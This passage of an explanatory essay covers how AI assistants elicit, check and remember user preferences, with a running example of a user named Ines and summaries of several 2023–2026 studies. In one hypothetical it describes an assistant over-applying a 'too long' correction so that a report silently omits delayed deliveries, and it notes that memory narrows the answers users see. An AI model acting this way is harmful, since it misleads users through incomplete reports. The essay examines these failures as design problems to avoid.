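Ines could spend a few minutes writing down what she wants before the assistant shows her anything. An assistant can also help her work it out. In *What Does Success Look Like?*, a 2025 study of preparing for meetings, people reported that talking to an assistant beforehand made unclear goals and criteria explicit, though we can't tell from their reports whether the criteria were better.

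People who write down their preferences without help leave things out or get them wrong. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a participant who wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The researchers proposed having a language model ask people questions instead. In their experiments, 388 people gave their preferences about which articles to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a short paragraph. Others spent five minutes answering GPT-4, which asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up borderline cases for them to judge. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers from what they had written earlier.

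GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on all three subjects, although the study was too small to establish this for the bread dilemma. This suggests that questions can capture people's preferences more accurately, at least for judgments made a few minutes later. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing.

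The questions could also have changed what people wanted. Li and colleagues compared how often each group said yes to each new case and saw no shift. With only 20 to 30 people per group, they could easily have missed a small shift, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

Asking Ines about a borderline case before showing her any flights might have helped her discover that connections mattered to her. But if the assistant asks whether 35 minutes in Frankfurt is enough, she can anchor on that number as easily as on one in an itinerary. Asking what might make her miss the meeting would avoid this.

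Answering questions can also make people less careful afterwards. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an assistant. Half answered two questions before each recommendation. Everyone received one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept a mistake about something the questions had covered. For example, someone who had asked for professional installation might overlook that the appointment missed the one-week deadline.

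Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations took people's answers into account. But a developer who sees fewer corrections after adding questions can't assume that the assistant has improved.

### Several drafts, or a plan to question

Showing several drafts can also keep any one of them from setting the standard. In the housing search, suggestions that differed in ways people hadn't mentioned helped them find better apartments. Similarly, the assistant could offer Ines a four-line joke for Rui, a personal note and a formal message from the team, since three solemn versions wouldn't help much. She would then see that she can choose the length, the tone and who is speaking.

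Reading two extra farewell messages takes perhaps a minute, but reading two extra versions of a 1,200-word report would take about ten minutes at an ordinary reading speed, so outlines would be more practical for long reports.

For longer jobs, many assistants show a plan before or alongside the finished work. People can read a plan quickly, but they can also quickly approve it without thinking. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that make people examine the plan. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in that step. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

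People prompted to look for assumptions missed the fewest planted errors, and those prompted to consider what might go wrong missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group without a prompt. So the experiment doesn't show that either prompt is better than no prompt.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In it, people who looked for assumptions were *less* accurate than those with no prompt. Accuracy was also higher on tasks with errors than on tasks without them, although the raw figures show the opposite. An accidental swap of accurate and inaccurate answers in the analysis would explain both reversals, but that is only a guess.

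The prompts caused no detectable increase in overall mental effort. Participants rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, although the combination didn't produce significantly better results than either one alone. Unlike the general warnings that failed to change how people edited AI drafts, these prompts direct attention to a particular step. They might help Ines notice that the assistant had assumed an airport hotel was acceptable. But the experiment measured whether people found errors that researchers had planted, which is easier to score than whether a plan matches what someone wants.

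### Asking what a correction means

When Ines says "too long", the assistant could ask what makes the text too long and whether she means only this email. Each question takes a few seconds to answer, but answering several every time would become tiresome, so the assistant should ask only when the answer would change what it does later. It should also quote her exact words, because people can defend a preference that someone has misreported to them.

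Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a longer conversation of this kind. In their first study, 21 people watched a simulated character gather apples among orchards owned by different characters, and said whether the character behaved respectfully. A language model guessed which features they were using to decide and suggested others to consider. After they replied, the model asked about an example it was unsure of. A second study, with nine people, used dilemmas in which a driverless car has to harm someone.

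| | Respectful behavior | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions after the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Correct predictions from critiques without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Correct predictions by a small model trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Average length of the dialogue | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Estimated time to label 30 cases | 8 minutes | 7 minutes |

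The last row assumes that people labeled 30 cases at the same pace as the 50 they labeled in the study. On the car dilemmas, labeling was faster and more accurate than the dialogue, though the small model was given each dilemma already described in 26 numbers. The dialogue was more useful for "respect", which participants defined in very different ways.

These gains are in predicting people's later judgments, which the dialogue may also have changed. Participants labeled the test cases after hearing the model's suggestions, and several told interviewers that the suggestions had made them reconsider. The predictions could have improved partly because people adopted criteria that were already in the transcript. Checking this would require some participants to label the cases without having the dialogue first. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024)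 cites consumer research in which self-reflection made people report their preferences more accurately, so the improvement may well be real. But accurate prediction alone can't show whether someone discovered a criterion or accepted one the model suggested.

### Rehearsing on simulated cases

People can also correct an assistant before its mistakes affect anyone. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that organizes seminars by emailing speakers, following up and filling the available dates. Organizers first rehearse with language models playing the speakers, so a simulated day passes in a minute or two. The system turns their edits and decisions into email templates, written policies and "stop hooks", which tell the agent when to pause and ask.

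In the paper's example, a professor asks to speak over Zoom. No policy covers this, so the agent asks the organizer, who replies, "Zoom is allowed." The system saves that as a rule for anyone who asks later. The organizer doesn't have to answer the same question again, but the rule may be too broad. An organizer might make an exception for a busy professor but still want students from the same building to come in person.

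Ten people used the system on two consecutive days. Their average rating of how much they relied on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7. Reported effort fell from 3.20 to 1.88, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this came from better rules and how much from getting used to the software. One participant said they had edited less the second time because the system had learned their style. That is plausible, but the study measured comfort, reliance and effort, so lower standards could also explain the reduced editing.

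Rehearsal also takes a lot of time. Two organizers each rehearsed for at least two hours before using the system for real events. Between them they ran three events, each with 6 to 11 invited speakers. One organizer found further rehearsal necessary because "real life is super complex". For a single small event, writing the emails by hand might well be quicker. The time is easier to justify if the organizer can reuse the rules.

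### How one complaint becomes a general rule

To remember corrections between conversations, an assistant has to decide what to store and when to use it. *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, in which the agent writes a note after each session on the user's preferences, when they apply and what satisfied them. The system adds the note to a memory that the agent receives at the start of the next session, and picks out relevant parts as the conversation continues.

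Most of the tests used simulated users, each with three fixed preferences about how the agent should help. With the model Llama-3.3-70B, memory reduced how often users had to enforce a preference from 2.98 to 1.96 times per session and raised the share of problems solved from 41.8% to 46.4%. The simulated users ignored help that broke their preferences, so the share of problems solved partly measures how well the agent followed those preferences.

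In a study with 19 people, conversations also became shorter and satisfaction rose when the assistant had a memory. But participants found the personalization less effective when they moved between writing, mathematics and coding. They had adopted their preferences for the study, so the results don't show how well such a memory handles preferences that people are still forming.

Suppose Ines asks for an email to a hotel about late check-in. The assistant writes 240 words, she says "too long", and she accepts an 80-word version. Several rules fit this correction, and the assistant could store any of them. If it then cuts by two-thirds wherever the stored rule seems relevant, her later texts come out as follows.

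| Stored rule | Next hotel email | Email about a client's contract | Monthly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 words | 300 words | 1,200 words |
| Keep hotel emails short | 80 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Keep emails short | 80 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Ines prefers short answers | 80 | 100 | 400 |

With the broadest rule, the next monthly report leaves out two delayed deliveries. Ines doesn't know they are missing, so she accepts the report. The assistant may then note that she was happy with 400 words, which seems to confirm the rule. If she later asks for more detail, it may store "except the monthly report" and keep cutting the quarterly one. After half a year, she may have come to think of 400 words as the normal length for a report.

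*MemFail* (2026), a test of memory systems, counts this kind of broadening as an error, such as storing a liking for sushi as a liking for Asian food. An assistant can also apply a preference too broadly even if the stored wording is accurate. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a preference should apply, using 1,227 pairs of situations. Models often picked the appropriate reply from a list, but when they wrote their own replies, they applied the preference in both situations. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that models that followed preferences more closely also applied them more often where they didn't belong. Neither better reasoning nor instructions to be selective fully solved this.

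*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) proposes making the model decide whether each stored preference is relevant before it answers, which takes no effort from the user. Making every rule as narrow as possible isn't a good solution, because users would have to repeat themselves. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that models already do worse at applying a preference to new cases that share its underlying reason.

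People don't always like heavy personalization. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that users preferred the answer that drew on memory 43.3% of the time when the model used memory conservatively, but only 34.6% of the time when it used memory aggressively. These figures measure satisfaction, and Ines might be satisfied with a report that left out the delays.

Memory can also reduce the variety of answers people see. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models open-ended questions that were related to a stored preference but didn't require applying it. They sampled ten answers to each question. With memory systems, all ten were essentially the same for about 34% of questions, compared with 9.5% when the model received the full conversation history. If Ines's assistant suggests only tram hotels, she is less likely to find out that she would prefer something else.

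### What memory tests score

People's corrections also reveal whether they want an assistant to ask before acting, how much they want it to explain and when they want reminders. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could learn these preferences. Four simulated users, modeled on television characters, each had 14 of them, some of which differed between work and personal life. Over 99 sessions covering four simulated months, the users reacted to what the agent did but never named the setting they wanted. Five of each user's preferences changed during that period.

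The researchers compared *file memory*, a running summary that the agent reads in full, with three retrieval systems, which search stored material for text related to the current message.

| Correct choices, averaged over four models | No memory | Retrieval systems | File memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference at the end | 49.6% | 49.9–50.0% | 59.2% |
| Both work and personal settings, where they differ | 21.8% | 19.9–22.2% | 14.4% |
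| Both before and after a change | 11.2% | 10.8–15.0% | 25.4% |

Random choices would have matched 45.2% of the final preferences, so even file memory gave a modest improvement. When told the correct setting, the agents chose it almost every time, so the main problem was getting them the right information when they needed it.

The retrieval systems had trouble because a complaint often shares few words with the next task. One system stored a user's objection to an unrequested reminder, but its search found only the reminder. File memory instead often carried a preference from one part of life into another. When one user asked the agent to handle personal tasks one at a time, file memory stored this as a general rule and recorded a later correction at work as a narrow exception. Three of the four models kept applying the general rule at work. These scores measure accuracy against settings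 the researchers had fixed, so they don't show whether an agent can recognize a preference that its own behavior has shaped.

### Keeping the evidence and asking again

Storing the output that prompted each correction could prevent some of these mistakes. If Ines's "too long" stays attached to the 240-word hotel email, the assistant can check what she was objecting to before it shortens a report. This takes no extra work from her, though the assistant keeps more of her correspondence. She could also regrade the old outputs if her criteria changed. Mehri and colleagues found that memories built from interaction sometimes worked better than giving the agent the user's exact preferences, and suggest this was because the memories also described when and how to apply those preferences. That supports storing context, but it isn't a direct test of storing the original draft.

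The assistant could also let rules expire. Ines's refusal to land after midnight is a settled habit and could stay in force for years, while the €170 limit from one hurried booking might lapse after a few months. When a rule expired, the assistant would ask Ines whether it still applied, which could reveal changes it would probably miss otherwise. If it had 40 rules and renewed each one four times a year, Ines would answer about three questions a week. The assistant could ask fewer by checking only rules that are recent, numerical or about to affect something important.

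When a rule comes up for renewal, it is easy to say yes to "Do you still want short reports?" The assistant would learn more by asking how long the next report should be and what it needs to cover, without mentioning the old rule. This might take Ines half a minute instead of one click. If she asks for 1,000 words, the assistant should show her the old complaint and the email that prompted it, in case she has forgotten a good reason for the rule. If she asks for 400, she may want short reports or may have got used to them. Hiding the rule doesn't undo six months of reading short reports, so the assistant could write the next one at full length to show her what the others left out.
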